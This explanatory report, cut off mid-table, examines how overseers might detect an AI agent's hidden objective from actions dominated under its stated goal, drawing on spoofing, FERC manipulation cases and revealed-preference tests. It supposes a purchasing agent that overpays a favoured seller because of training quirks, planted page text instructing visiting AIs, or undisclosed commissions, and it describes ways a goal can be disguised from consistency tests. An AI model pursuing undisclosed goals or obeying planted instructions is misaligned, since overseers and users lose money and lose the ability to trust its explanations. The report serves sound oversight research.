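# Detecting hidden objectives from actions dominated under an agent's stated goal

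## Background: traders' orders, AI agents and stated goals

Market regulators sometimes infer that a trader is manipulating prices from trades or orders that make no sense as attempts to profit. A trader who keeps selling below the best available price gives up money on every sale, so an investigator will ask what else the trader owns that gains when the price falls. Overseers could reason the same way about AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement to pursue a goal someone has given them. Decision theorists call an action dominated if an available alternative would have served the goal better in every circumstance. An overseer who sees an agent take such an action has some reason to suspect that it is working toward something else.

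It is harder to say how good a reason this is. Markets are a sensible place to start because electronic exchanges keep detailed records of orders and courts have had to decide what those records prove.

### Orders and the order book

An order book is an exchange's live list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. More than half of the world's financial markets used order books to match buyers and sellers when Gould, Porter and colleagues surveyed the research in *Limit order books* (2010). The offers in the book are called limit orders. A limit order to buy commits the trader to buy up to a certain quantity at no more than a stated price, and a limit order to sell commits the trader to sell up to a certain quantity at no less. *Understanding Order Types*, published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission for small investors, gives the example of someone who will pay no more than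 $10 for a share. They submit a limit order at $10, and the purchase goes through only at $10 or lower, so it may never happen. The highest price among the waiting buy orders is the bid, the lowest among the waiting sell orders is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread.

When a new order arrives, the exchange's software looks for a waiting order on the other side at a compatible price. If it finds one, the two trade at once, which traders call a fill. Otherwise, the new order joins the book. Better-priced orders trade first, and at equal prices the older order goes first. Fills can be partial. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example with Microsoft shares. A buyer asks for 2,000 shares at up to $24.08, and the book holds two sell orders of 500 at $24.069, one of 500 at $24.07 and one of 200 at $24.08. The buyer gets 1,700 shares, each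 at the price its seller had posted, and the other 300 become a buy order in the book at $24.08.

A limit order is a real commitment, since anyone may trade against it while it stands, but its owner can cancel it, or its unfilled part, at any moment before it trades. Gould and colleagues note that traders usually cancel because they no longer want to trade at that price. Venue rules cause some other cancellations. The currency platform Hotspot FX, for example, cleared its whole book at 5pm each day so that stale orders would not pile up. Patient traders accept the risk of never trading in exchange for the chance of a better price, so it is normal for an order to go unfilled and then disappear.

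In an order book, unlike a sealed-bid auction, all participants can continuously see the standing bids and offers, according to the *Futures Glossary* of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures market regulator. Traders treat these orders as evidence about supply and demand. If far more people seem to want to sell than to buy, the price will probably fall, and traders can profit by selling before it does.

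### A spoof, step by step

Spoofing is placing an order to buy or sell with the intent to cancel it before it is filled. Congress outlawed it in 2010, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Judge Ripple (2017), in the opinion upholding a trader's conviction in *United States v. Michael Coscia*, describes the simplest version as a small order on one side of the market and large orders on the other.

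In this invented example, traders are buying and selling a futures contract, an agreement to buy or sell a commodity later at a price fixed now. Genuine traders are offering to buy 20 contracts at $10.02, 30 at $10.01 and 50 at $9.99. Others are offering to sell 20 at $10.03, 30 at $10.04 and 50 at $10.05. The spoofer wants to buy 10 contracts at $10.00, but the lowest offer to sell is at $10.03.

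| Step | Bid | Ask | Contracts on the buy side | Contracts on the sell side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | $10.02 | $10.03 | 100 | 100 |
| Spoofer places a real order to buy 10 at $10.00 | $10.02 | $10.03 | 110 | 100 |
| Spoofer places orders to sell 200 at $10.04 and 200 at $10.05 | $10.02 | $10.03 | 110 | 500 |
| Alarmed buyers withdraw from $10.02 and $10.01 | $10.00 | $10.03 | 60 | 500 |
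| A nervous holder sells 10 at $10.00, filling the real order | $9.99 | $10.03 | 50 | 500 |
| Spoofer cancels the 400 | $9.99 | $10.03 | 50 | 100 |
| The buyers come back | $10.02 | $10.03 | 100 | 100 |

The spoofer has paid $10.00 per unit for contracts that would have cost $10.03 per unit a moment earlier. If each of the 10 contracts covers 1,000 units of the commodity, that saves $300. The spoofer can then reverse the scheme, using a small real sell order and large false buy orders to sell the same contracts at an inflated price. Software can do all of this in under a second and repeat it all day.

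The large orders have to look threatening without trading. If somebody bought all 400 contracts, the spoofer would have sold forty times as many as the real order was for, so the invented spoofer places the false orders above the ask. A buyer would have to take the 20 genuine contracts at $10.03 and then the 30 older ones at $10.04 before reaching them. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, say that real spoofers also seldom post false orders at the best price, where an execution program looking for a large block could fill them. Spoofers instead place them deeper in the book, at a distance chosen to move the price as much as possible with as little risk of a fill as possible.

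How far the false orders are from the best price also affects what other traders notice. A common predictor of the next price move is the imbalance (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a), where V_b is the volume waiting at the bid and V_a the volume waiting at the ask. In the example, the imbalance is zero both before and just after the false orders are placed, because 20 contracts still wait at each of the two best prices. But the buy side's share of the volume in the whole book drops from 52 percent to 18 percent. In a model that Fabre and Challet review, which weighs several price levels together, orders far from the best price may move the market more than orders close to it.

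The 400 contracts are useless as an attempt to sell, since the spoofer means to withdraw them before they can trade. The small purchase on the other side explains them. That purchase is the target, meaning the separate position or interest that gains from an action that looks senseless on its own. Without the target, the same 400 contracts could have come from a seller who changed their mind.

### AI agents and where their goals come from

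There is no settled definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses four working criteria instead. An agent acts with little supervision, can pursue a broad objective such as "make money" by breaking it into smaller steps, changes things in the world through tools (other programs and online services it can operate), and copes with vague instructions across a range of tasks. At the end of 2025, thirty widely used products met these criteria and some further ones about impact and availability: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that mainly operate a browser or a device, and 13 platforms for automating office work.

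This report uses words like "pursue", "choose" and "objective" as shorthand for what a computation does, without implying consciousness or human-like intention. Staufer and colleagues give a similar caveat about their own wording.

An agent's stated goal is the objective that people have given it, or that it claims to pursue, and against which overseers score its actions. This goal rarely has a single source. A model developer first trains the underlying model toward certain behavior, and the model then receives instructions in use. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks these instructions from highest to lowest authority: fixed rules that nobody can override, OpenAI's own adjustable rules, instructions from the product's developer, the user's request, and defaults that context can displace. Anthropic's January 2026 announcement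 of a new constitution for its Claude models similarly names Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its models, and the end users as three parties whose wishes count.

So the sentence a user types is only part of the agent's goal. Users often cannot see the developer's instructions, and developers may not know what OpenAI has added above theirs. The agent also has standing duties that no one repeats for each task. OpenAI wants its models to keep side effects small, to prefer steps a person can reverse, and to ask when an instruction is unclear. If a user tells an agent to delete old emails and it archives them instead, it may look disobedient while following its rules exactly.

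A hidden objective is one that shapes an agent's actions but that the agent has not disclosed to its overseers. Suppose an office manager tells a purchasing agent to buy 200 desk chairs of a given model at the lowest total cost. Two sellers, Alder and Birch, stock the chair. They ship from the same warehouse, use the same courier and offer the same guarantee, but Alder charges $52 per chair and Birch charges $47. The agent buys from Alder. The office pays $1,000 more than it had to, whether the courier is early or late and whether the chairs arrive whole or broken. If the agent chose Alder because of an undisclosed tendency to send it business, that tendency is a hidden objective.

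The agent could have come to favor Alder in several ways, none of which requires it to be scheming. Purchases from Alder may have gone through more smoothly in training, so that the agent was rewarded for choosing Alder as well as for completing the task. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways when the situation changes. Alder may also have planted text on its product page instructing any visiting AI to buy there. OpenAI tells its models to treat such text as information with no authority, and lists being misled by it among the known risks. Finally, the company that sells the agent may take a commission from Alder and have written a preference for it into instructions that the office manager never sees.

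### Why look at actions at all

An alternative is to ask the agent why it chose Alder, but its answer may be false, or true but missing the part that matters. People's answers can have the same problem. When investigators asked the trader in the Coscia case why his program withdrew large orders that were in danger of filling but not small ones, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

A further difficulty with an AI agent is that the same trained model produces both the purchase and the explanation. A model that accidentally learned to favor Alder may have no access to that fact, and may still produce a fluent paragraph about reliability and value. Some of OpenAI's models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but OpenAI shows users and developers at most a summary, partly for competitive reasons and partly because the raw text may contain material that breaks its rules.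 Outsiders can't fill this gap from documentation either. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries they tried to complete for their thirty agents. The office's records, however, show the purchase and its price.

### The inference in four premises

Written out, the argument from a dominated action to a hidden objective runs as follows.

1. The stated goal is definite enough for an overseer to score actions against it.
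2. The action was dominated under that goal.
3. The agent was able to see the better option and to take it.
4. Some other objective explains the choice.

Conclusion: the agent probably pursues that other objective.

The chair purchase satisfies all four, but small changes would make it fail. If the manager had asked for "good chairs at a sensible price", nobody could say that $52 was the wrong answer. The example also fails, less visibly, if the developer has told the agent to use only sellers on an approved list and Birch is not on it. The manager's request is still definite, but it leaves out part of the goal, so an overseer who scores the agent against that request alone will flag an agent that followed its instructions.

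Or suppose that Birch ships from a different warehouse. Alder is then the better purchase in some circumstances, such as a flood at Birch's warehouse, and its higher price may be reasonable as insurance. Choosing Alder is therefore no longer dominated. It might still be a poor decision, but people and machines make poor decisions for many reasons, and the argument depends on ruling out every belief about the world that would have made the choice a good one.

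The agent's view of the options matters as much as the overseer's. If Birch's listing was on a second page of results that never loaded, the agent bought the cheapest chair it could find. If the listing did load and the agent misread $47 as $74, it made a mistake. OpenAI lists "misaligned goals" and "execution errors" as separate risks, but an overseer who sees only a bad purchase cannot tell whether a misaligned goal or an execution error caused it.

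The requirement that some other objective explain the choice seems the easiest of the four to meet, and it is too easy if taken loosely, because one can invent an objective to fit any action. For example, saying that an agent bought from Alder because it wanted to buy from Alder explains nothing. The explanation in the spoofing example is stronger because the same records show the target, a real order that filled seconds or less before the trader canceled the false ones. For the purchasing agent, an overseer would want comparable evidence, such as the commission agreement or the planted text, or at least a prediction that could fail. If the agent favors Alder, it should also overpay Alder for desks and lamps, and it should stop favoring "Alder" when the manager swaps the two sellers' names.

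Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is only probable. How probable it is depends on how often agents with no hidden objective do the same thing, which we can't tell from the action alone. The conclusion is also only that the agent was pursuing another objective, not that it was hiding it. An agent that took "lowest total cost" to include the cost of dealing with an unfamiliar seller was also pursuing something other than what the manager meant, but it might have said so at once if asked.

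## When an action is dominated under a goal

Decision theorists have a test for whether any belief would have made a single choice a good one. The test is useful to an overseer, who can't list everything an agent might have believed, because it doesn't require such a list. Choices that unfold over time are harder to test, because an agent can learn something halfway through and sensibly abandon what it started.

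### Dominance in a single choice

The test needs a table with a row for each available action and a column for each state of the world, or way things could turn out. Each cell holds a payoff, a number for how well the action serves the goal in that state. Suppose an agent whose goal is to make money has to fill one shelf in a shop. The shop is invented, but the payoffs come from an example in *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011).

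| Action | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Stock umbrellas | 2 | 0 |
| Stock sunglasses | 0 | 2 |
| Leave the shelf empty | 0 | 0 |

An action is strictly dominated if some alternative has a higher payoff in every state. It is weakly dominated if some alternative's payoff is at least as high in every state and higher in at least one. Umbrellas weakly dominate the empty shelf because they earn more in rain and the same in sun. Neither product strictly dominates it, because each ties with it in one state. But if the agent tossed a coin to choose between umbrellas and sunglasses, it would earn 1 on average in either weather. This random mix strictly dominates the empty shelf. In symbols, a mix α strictly dominates an action a if u(α, ω) > u(a, ω) for every state ω, where u(α, ω) is the mix's average payoff in that state.

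The coin-toss mix proves that, whatever the agent believed about the weather, either umbrellas or sunglasses would have been a better choice than the one it made. Shops aren't expected to choose their stock this way. If the agent thought that rain had probability p, it would expect umbrellas to earn 2p and sunglasses 2(1 − p), and at least one of these is always 1 or more.

Now suppose the shop can rent out the empty shelf for a fixed sum. At a rent of 0.9, the coin toss still does better in both kinds of weather. At a rent of 1.2, no mix does, and renting is the best choice if the shop believes the odds of rain are even, because either product then earns only 1 on average. Renting stops being dominated at a rent of exactly 1, which is also the lowest rent that some belief can justify.

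By the Wald–Pearce lemma, an action is optimal under no belief exactly when some alternative, or mix of alternatives, strictly dominates it. A strictly dominated action is never optimal, because an alternative that yields more utility in every state also yields more on average under any belief. For the converse, *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) describes a game in which nature picks the belief that makes the action look as good as possible and the agent picks the alternative that makes it look as bad as possible. The order of moves doesn't matter in games of this kind, so if there is a better alternative for every belief, there must be a single alternative, perhaps a mix, that is better under all of them.

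Strict dominance is therefore the right test for an observer who knows an agent's goal but not its beliefs. No forecast could justify a strictly dominated action under that goal, so the observer doesn't need to know what the agent believed. If the action isn't strictly dominated, some forecast would justify it, and the observer would need evidence about the agent's actual beliefs.

Weak dominance is much poorer evidence. If the shop had only umbrellas to sell, an agent that was certain of sun would lose nothing by leaving the shelf empty. Pearce proved that weakly dominated actions are those that are never optimal for an agent who gives every state some chance, so such an action can be optimal only if the agent rules out some state. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) includes the related result that an action is the single best choice under no belief exactly when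 some mix of the other actions does at least as well in every state. An agent may lose nothing by taking such an action, but its goal never gives it a positive reason to.

The test is only as good as the table, which has to include unlikely states such as the flood at Birch's warehouse.

### Choices that unfold over time

Most records show several actions in a row. De Oliveira and Lamba begin with the example of a CEO who can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. After both rounds, the project returns 4 if conditions are good and nothing if they are bad.

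| Conditions | Don't invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Suppose the CEO invests once and then pulls back. The company loses 1 whatever the conditions, and it would have lost nothing by staying out. This sequence is apparently dominated, meaning that another sequence, or a mix of sequences, does strictly better in every state. A critic might call the CEO incompetent, or ask whether the money from the first round went to one of the CEO's friends.

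Investing and then pulling back can have an innocent explanation. Suppose the CEO thought that good and bad conditions were equally likely and expected a market study to show which they faced before the second round. Half the time they would go on and earn 2, and half the time they would pull back and lose 1. The average gain was 0.5, so investing was better than staying out. If the study then showed bad conditions, pulling back lost 1, while going on would have lost 2. Both decisions were right when the CEO made them. The critic looked only at the first two columns of the table and missed the third, which gave the reason for investing.

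De Oliveira and Lamba's other example is a firm that can bet on technology X or technology Y, either now or later. If it waits, its payoff is multiplied by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1.

| Winner | Bet on X now | Bet on Y now | Wait, then bet on X | Wait, then bet on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 3 | 5δ | 3δ |
| Y | 3 | 5 | 3δ | 5δ |

Waiting and then betting on X appears dominated, because betting on X at once pays more whichever technology wins. But as with the CEO, the firm may have waited to learn which technology would win, so whether waiting was dominated depends on whether anything it could have learned was worth the delay.

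A firm that waits gets at most 5δ, and a firm that bets now gets at least 3, so waiting can't be optimal if δ is below 3/5. But the firm can also toss a coin now and bet accordingly, which gets it 4 on average whichever technology wins, so waiting can't be optimal unless δ is at least 4/5. At 4/5 or above, waiting can be optimal for a firm that starts with even odds and expects to learn the winner, because it expects 5δ from waiting and 4 from betting now.

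If δ is 0.7, even a firm that was sure to learn the winner would get only 3.5 by waiting. No prior belief or news could justify the delay, so the sequence is dominated. If δ is 0.9, such a firm would get 4.5, and the same behavior is rationalizable, meaning optimal for the goal under at least one possible set of beliefs and information.

### Deviation rules

The CEO and the impatient firm differ in what advice they could have followed at the time. A CEO who doesn't yet know whether they will pull back can't follow the advice "don't invest if you are going to pull back". They could follow the advice "don't invest", but that would leave them 2 worse off whenever conditions turned out to be good and they would have gone on. The firm, however, can follow the advice "if you are thinking of waiting, toss a coin and bet now". When δ is below 4/5, this leaves it better off on average, whatever it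 would have learned by waiting.

De Oliveira and Lamba make the idea exact with deviation rules. A deviation rule D gives a replacement, which may be a random mix, for every sequence that the agent might have followed. It may not use later information. The replacement for the first action can depend only on the first action, the replacement for the first two only on the first two, and so on. Otherwise the rule could treat two agents differently before either had learned anything that set them apart. A sequence a is truly dominated if there is a deviation rule that meets two conditions:

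- u(D(a), ω) > u(a, ω) for every state ω.
- u(D(b), ω) ≥ u(b, ω) for every sequence b and every state ω.

The rule must improve on what the agent did without worsening the outcome of anything else the agent might have done. "Don't invest" improves on investing and pulling back, but it violates the second condition because a CEO who would have invested twice in good conditions would gain 0 instead of 2.

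Their main theorem is that a sequence can't be rationalized exactly when it is truly dominated. With only one decision, this reduces to the Wald–Pearce lemma. A defender can therefore clear an agent by describing one course of beliefs and news, however unlikely, under which the sequence would have been optimal. To show that no such course exists, an accuser needs just one deviation rule, which a computer can search for by linear programming, a standard optimization method. The search is often small. In the CEO's problem, for example, only three of the 27 deviation rules that involve no randomness matter.

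The theorem assumes that information arrives regardless of what the agent does, but sometimes an agent has to act to learn. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) gives an example in which an agent chooses left, center or right, twice. Left always gives a payoff of 0. Center gives 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and right does the reverse. Playing left first is truly dominated, because a coin toss between center and right would give 0.5 on average. But if playing left is the only way to learn the state, an agent that considers both states equally likely gives up 0.5 in the first round and gains 0.5 in the second, because it then knows which action gives 1. Left is therefore as good a first choice as center or right.

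Makris and Renou prove a version of the theorem for such cases, using a stricter definition of dominance, so fewer sequences count as dominated. This version may be needed when a trader places a small order to see how the market reacts, or when a purchasing agent buys one chair from an unfamiliar seller to test the quality.

### From one case to many

One abandoned project is no evidence that a CEO invested for bad reasons, but many abandoned projects across companies may be evidence that some CEOs did. Among companies that invest in the first round, let γ be the share that pull back. Each of these loses 1, and each of the others earns at most 2, so the average payoff is at most 2(1 − γ) − γ = 2 − 3γ. Each company could have had 0 by staying out. If more than two thirds pull back, the average across all the investors is below 0, so they can't all have been investing for good reasons.

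De Oliveira and Lamba prove that two thirds is the exact limit by constructing a case that reaches it. Conditions are good half the time, and the CEO knows only that before the first round. The CEO then gets a report, which is always negative when conditions are bad and positive two thirds of the time when they are good. Two thirds of all reports are negative. After a negative report, the chance of good conditions is one in four, which is just low enough for pulling back to be reasonable. In the example of the waiting firm, at most a share of 3 − 2/δ of firms can rationally wait and then bet on X when δ is at least 4/5. That limit is half of all firms when δ is 4/5 and about 78 percent when δ is 0.9.

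An observer who also knows how conditions turned out can apply a sharper test. A company gains 3 by continuing instead of pulling back if conditions are good, and loses 1 if they are bad. So if conditions were good for more than a quarter of the abandoned projects, the CEOs were pulling back too readily, even if only a few of them pulled back.

These limits assume that all agents have the same payoffs and that each agent's news is independent of the others', though their sources of information may differ. The theorem about single sequences needs neither assumption. De Oliveira and Lamba point out that if every company sees the same public signal, first encouraging and then discouraging, all of them may rationally invest and then pull back. As evidence, a thousand cases that share one piece of news are closer to one case than to a thousand independent ones.

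Small samples are a problem even when the news is independent. If each company has a two-thirds chance of pulling back, there is about a 30 percent chance that at least 8 out of 10 will do so by luck, but less than a 1 percent chance that at least 80 out of 100 will.

### Placing and canceling an order

A trader who places an order and then cancels it is in much the same position as the CEO who invests and pulls back. Suppose, for illustration, that an order earns the trader at most 2 if it fills, that placing and canceling it costs c in fees and effort, and that not ordering earns 0. By the same reasoning as before, the trader can rationally cancel at most a fraction 2/(2 + c) of orders.

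| Cost of placing and canceling (c) | Highest cancellation rate that news can explain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 0.10 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% |
| 0 | 100% |

News can explain any one cancellation, such as when the trader offers to sell and then withdraws the offer because a report suggests that the price will rise. But it can't explain every cancellation rate. If canceling costs 1, a trader who cancels 90 percent of a large number of independent orders is either bad at trading or gaining something that the table leaves out.

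This argument weakens as the cost of canceling falls, and it fails when the cost is zero. Placing and canceling an order then earns the same as not ordering in every state, so the sequence doesn't even appear strictly dominated. Canceling is close to free on many electronic exchanges, where honest traders cancel most of their orders. When the cost is this small, any minor benefit the investigator overlooked could reverse the result. For example, a trader may place an order early to get ahead of others at the same price, then cancel it if that place in the queue turns out to be worthless.

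If canceling is free, the result about ties implies that an order the trader is certain to cancel is never the single best choice under any belief. A false order is therefore still odd, because the goal of trading at a profit gives no reason to place it. But that goal gives no reason against placing it either, so dominance alone can't expose a spoofer who cancels for free, and an investigator has to look for the target.

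A trader who meant to cancel from the start and one who canceled because of bad news leave the same two entries in the exchange's records, an order and a cancellation. A high cancellation rate helps tell them apart only if the trader decided on each cancellation separately. If a trader withdraws ten orders because of one headline, that is one decision, and an investigator who counts it as ten will overstate the evidence.

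### Risk aversion

So far the payoffs have been amounts of money, and the agent has cared only about the average. A risk-averse agent will accept a lower average for more certainty. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that greater risk aversion can add sequences to the rationalizable set but never remove any. So if a sequence can't be rationalized for a risk-averse agent, it can't be rationalized for a less risk-averse one either.

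The waiting firm shows why. Suppose δ is 0.78, so a firm that waits and learns the winner gets 3.9 for certain. Tossing a coin now pays either 3 or 5, with an average of 4, so waiting is dominated for a firm that cares only about the average. But if the firm values money by its logarithm, a standard way to model caution, the coin toss is worth the same to it as a certain 3.87, and it prefers to wait. An overseer who assumed that the firm was indifferent to risk would have flagged it merely for being cautious.

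*The comparative statics of dominance* (2025) contains a converse for single choices. Apart from degenerate cases, a change in payoffs that only ever adds to an agent's undominated actions must make the agent more risk-averse. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) cites a 2016 result by the economist Jonathan Weinstein that the only actions a sufficiently risk-averse agent can never justify are those dominated by a single alternative, rather than by a coin toss between alternatives. An overseer who doesn't know an agent's attitude to risk is therefore safest with cases in which one alternative was better in every state. For instance, when δ is below 3/5, any firm that prefers more money to less does better by betting on X at once than by waiting.

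### When the goal is unknown

An observer who knows part of an agent's goal can use the agent's choices to help infer the rest. Someone who assumes the firm is rational but doesn't know δ can conclude from a single decision to wait that δ is at least 4/5. If 70 percent of firms in the same position wait and then bet on X, δ must be at least 0.87.

Economists also have a test for observers who know only that more of each good is better under the goal. It comes from the study of revealed preference, in which economists infer what people want from what they buy at different prices. Suppose an office's purchasing agent spends $5,000 a month on chairs and desks.

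| Month | Chair price | Desk price | Purchase | Cost of the other month's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $100 | $200 | 10 chairs, 20 desks | $4,000 |
| April | $200 | $100 | 20 chairs, 10 desks | $4,000 |

In both March and April, the agent could have bought the other month's furniture and had $1,000 left over for more, so it seems to have preferred March's furniture in March and April's in April. No fixed goal that values more chairs and more desks fits both purchases.

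The general rule against such circles is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. In the form given by *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026), if a chain of choices reveals one purchase to be at least as good as another, no choice may reveal the second to be strictly better than the first. Afriat's theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967, is that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when there is some goal that they all serve as well as the budget allows. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives a version that a computer can check. For each purchase k, the computer looks for a number φ_k (how good the purchase was) and a positive number λ_k (how much an extra dollar was worth at the time) such that, for every pair of purchases k and s,

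φ_s ≤ φ_k + λ_k × (cost of purchase s at k's prices − cost of purchase k at k's prices).

If such numbers exist, we can use them to construct a goal that fits the data. Any other goal that ranks the purchases in the same order fits equally well.

Real records contain errors, and a single one can make a whole data set fail, so it is common to measure how badly the data fail. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction of each budget that the observer can count while still finding no contradiction. For the furniture purchases it is 0.8, because each alternative cost 80 percent of what the agent spent. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) describes the index as the most common such measure and interprets a score of 0.9 as 90 percent efficiency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the index can equal 1 even though GARP fails, if an alternative cost exactly as much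 as the budget. Another measure, the Houtman–Maks index, is the largest share of the purchases that are consistent with one another.

If the observer knows how the errors are distributed, Krishnamurthy's statistical test is more principled. The observer finds the smallest allowance that would make the inequalities hold, then simulates the errors many times to see how large an allowance they alone could require. If the smallest allowance is far larger than the errors would explain, the observer rejects the idea that the agent was maximizing anything. This keeps the chance of rejecting a real maximizer below a level the observer picks in advance. The observer can also reduce the chance of accepting an agent with no consistent goal by giving the agent prices that make inconsistency more likely to show.

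However, the test has a basic weakness as a way to find hidden objectives, because an agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal will pass it. If a purchasing agent always spends its whole budget on Alder's chairs, no matter how cheap Birch's are, its choices fit the goal of having as many of Alder's chairs as possible. Failing the test doesn't prove there is a hidden objective either, since the office manager may have changed their mind between March and April. Finite data can't even distinguish between broad types of goal. Krishnamurthy notes that if any goal fits the purchases, so does one in which more is always better and each extra unit adds no more than the last, whether or not the agent's real goal is like that.

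An agent can also hide its goal from this test. Krishnamurthy describes how the designers of a military radar could alter its responses slightly so that its real goal only barely satisfies Afriat's inequalities, which makes the goal harder for an enemy running the test to identify. In simulations, this hid the goal to a significant degree with only small losses in performance.

Researchers have begun to apply revealed-preference tests to language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the results depend on the prompt, model, version and subject matter. It also notes that the theory assumes a single agent choosing within explicit budgets, while these studies have to treat the prompt as something like a budget and the generated text as something like a purchase. *Revealed Rationality* suggests testing consistency only within one fixed role or persona,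 since a model that answers first as a cautious retiree and then as a gambler will contradict itself even if it has no hidden objective.

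## Uneconomic trading as a sign of manipulation

The closest thing to a dominance test in market regulation is the search for uneconomic trading, meaning trades that lose money or give up profit when judged on their own. Investigators look for losses that are unusually large or keep recurring, and then for something else the trader owned that gained from the losing trades. They rarely try to show that a trade was worse than an alternative in every state of the world.

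### Trigger, target and nexus

*A Framework for the Analysis of Market Manipulation* (Ledgerwood and Carpenter, 2012) breaks a manipulation into a trigger, a target and a nexus. The trigger is the act that moves a price, such as a sale at a deliberate loss. The target is the position that gains from the move, and the nexus is the link between trigger and target, usually the price.

Suppose a published gas price index is the average price of all sales at one trading hub, weighted by volume. Other sellers have sold 60,000 units at $3.00. A trader could also sell 20,000 units at $3.00 but sells them at $2.80. This costs the trader $4,000 and lowers the index from $3.00 to $2.95. The trader also holds contracts that pay out if the index falls below $3.00. Whether the cheap sale makes sense depends on how many units those contracts cover.

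| Units covered by the contracts | Result on the gas sale | Result on the contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$4,000 | $0 | −$4,000 |
| 20,000 | −$4,000 | $1,000 | −$3,000 |
| 80,000 | −$4,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| 200,000 | −$4,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |

The gas sale is the same in every row. Judged on its own, it is strictly dominated, since selling at $3.00 would have earned $4,000 more whatever happened to gas prices afterward. But the last row is the only one where the trader has a reason to make it. In the first row, the trader probably made a mistake or needed cash in a hurry. The framework therefore requires both a loss and a target big enough to outweigh it.

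Ledgerwood and Carpenter write the condition for profit as R × G > L × X, where R is the size of the target, G its gain per unit, X the size of the trigger and L the loss per unit. In the gas example, selling X units at a loss of L each lowers an index of V units by LX/V. The contracts gain R times LX/V, which is more than LX exactly when R is greater than V. The contracts must therefore cover more than the 80,000 units in the index, however deep the discount. Fewer can be enough if other sellers see the lower price and cut their own.

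The trader doesn't need to dominate the market, because a seller who will accept much less than the going price has almost no competition, unlike one who wants more. The trader doesn't have to lie either. Other people assume that sellers want the best price they can get, so they take a sale at $2.80 as evidence of what gas is worth. Ledgerwood and Carpenter therefore regard deliberately uneconomic trading as a kind of fraud.

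### Louis Dreyfus and the wind farm

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale electricity and gas markets, has penalized many companies on this reasoning. Its Anti-Manipulation Rule, adopted in 2006, prohibits fraud, and a loss alone doesn't prove fraud. FERC treats uneconomic conduct as one indicator among several, including an illicit purpose and conduct inconsistent with market fundamentals such as the weather and power plant outages. Traders had to work much of this out from individual cases. FERC's staff first issued guidance on interpreting the rule in two white papers in 2016, according to Akin Gump's *Key Takeaways from FERC Enforcement’s Energy Trading Compliance and Market Manipulation Law*.

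All three indicators appear in a case against the trading company Louis Dreyfus Energy Services. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2014) settled the case. The company traded in the American Midwest's electricity market, which sets one price for each location a day ahead and another in real time. A virtual trader can buy electricity at the day-ahead price and sell the same amount at the real-time price without delivering or receiving any. Louis Dreyfus also held financial transmission rights, contracts that pay according to the day-ahead price difference between two locations. These differences arise when power lines are congested. A large virtual purchase at one location can add to the congestion there and so raise the value of such contracts.

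Louis Dreyfus held transmission rights at Velva, a small wind farm in North Dakota, that lost modest amounts until October 2009. In November it began making virtual purchases there, and the rights earned $873,209 that month and about $6 million by the end of February. FERC's staff attributed $3,334,000 of this to the virtual trades, which themselves lost $390,353. By that estimate, the company gained about $8.50 on the transmission rights (the target) for every dollar it lost on the virtual trades (the trigger). In March it cut its transmission rights at Velva by nearly two thirds and stopped virtual trading there.

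Xu Cheng, one of the traders, testified that he had expected cold weather to cause congestion. But he admitted that the congestion was unpredictable, and FERC found no sign that he or his colleagues had a way to predict it. Cheng's doctoral dissertation, written before he joined the company, was also evidence about his purpose. It explained how the owner of transmission rights could profit by using virtual trades to create congestion.

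The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a trader betting on winter congestion would also stop in March. The size of the loss is also debatable. The same traders made $314,159 on virtual trades at other locations nearby, so their net loss in the area was only $76,193. Louis Dreyfus maintained that the trading had been profitable, but it had left out a charge that the market operator levied on some virtual trades. FERC replied that the traders would have noticed the effect of the charge well before the end of February. The dissertation is such important evidence because a bad bet and careless accounting might explain the losses alone.

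Louis Dreyfus agreed to give up the $3,334,000 with interest and to pay a penalty of $4,072,257. Cheng paid $310,000. Neither admitted nor denied a violation. The law firm Akin Gump called the case a clear example of the "tool and target" approach that FERC's enforcement director, Norman Bay, had described to a Senate subcommittee that January. Ledgerwood and Carpenter call the tool the trigger.

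### City Power's trades for rebates

The target can be a payment rather than a trading position. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), City Power Marketing, a small Florida firm, made trades in 2010 that had almost no chance of profiting from prices, in order to collect a rebate. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained the trades in detail in *FERC v. City Power Marketing, LLC* (2016).

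City Power traded in the market run by PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia. In the type of trade at issue, a trader picks two locations, pays the day-ahead price difference between them and receives the real-time difference. In the court's example, the day-ahead difference is $30 per megawatt, so a trader pays $3,000 for 100 megawatts. The real-time difference is $45, so the trader receives $4,500 and makes a profit of $1,500 before costs.

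PJM also charged market participants for electricity lost as heat in the power lines, and collected more than the losses cost. It gave part of the surplus to traders who had paid to reserve transmission for their trades. At busy times, this rebate could exceed the total cost of a trade. FERC alleged that City Power exploited the rebate in three ways.

| Trade | Why prices hardly mattered | Net profit after rebates |
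|---|---|---|
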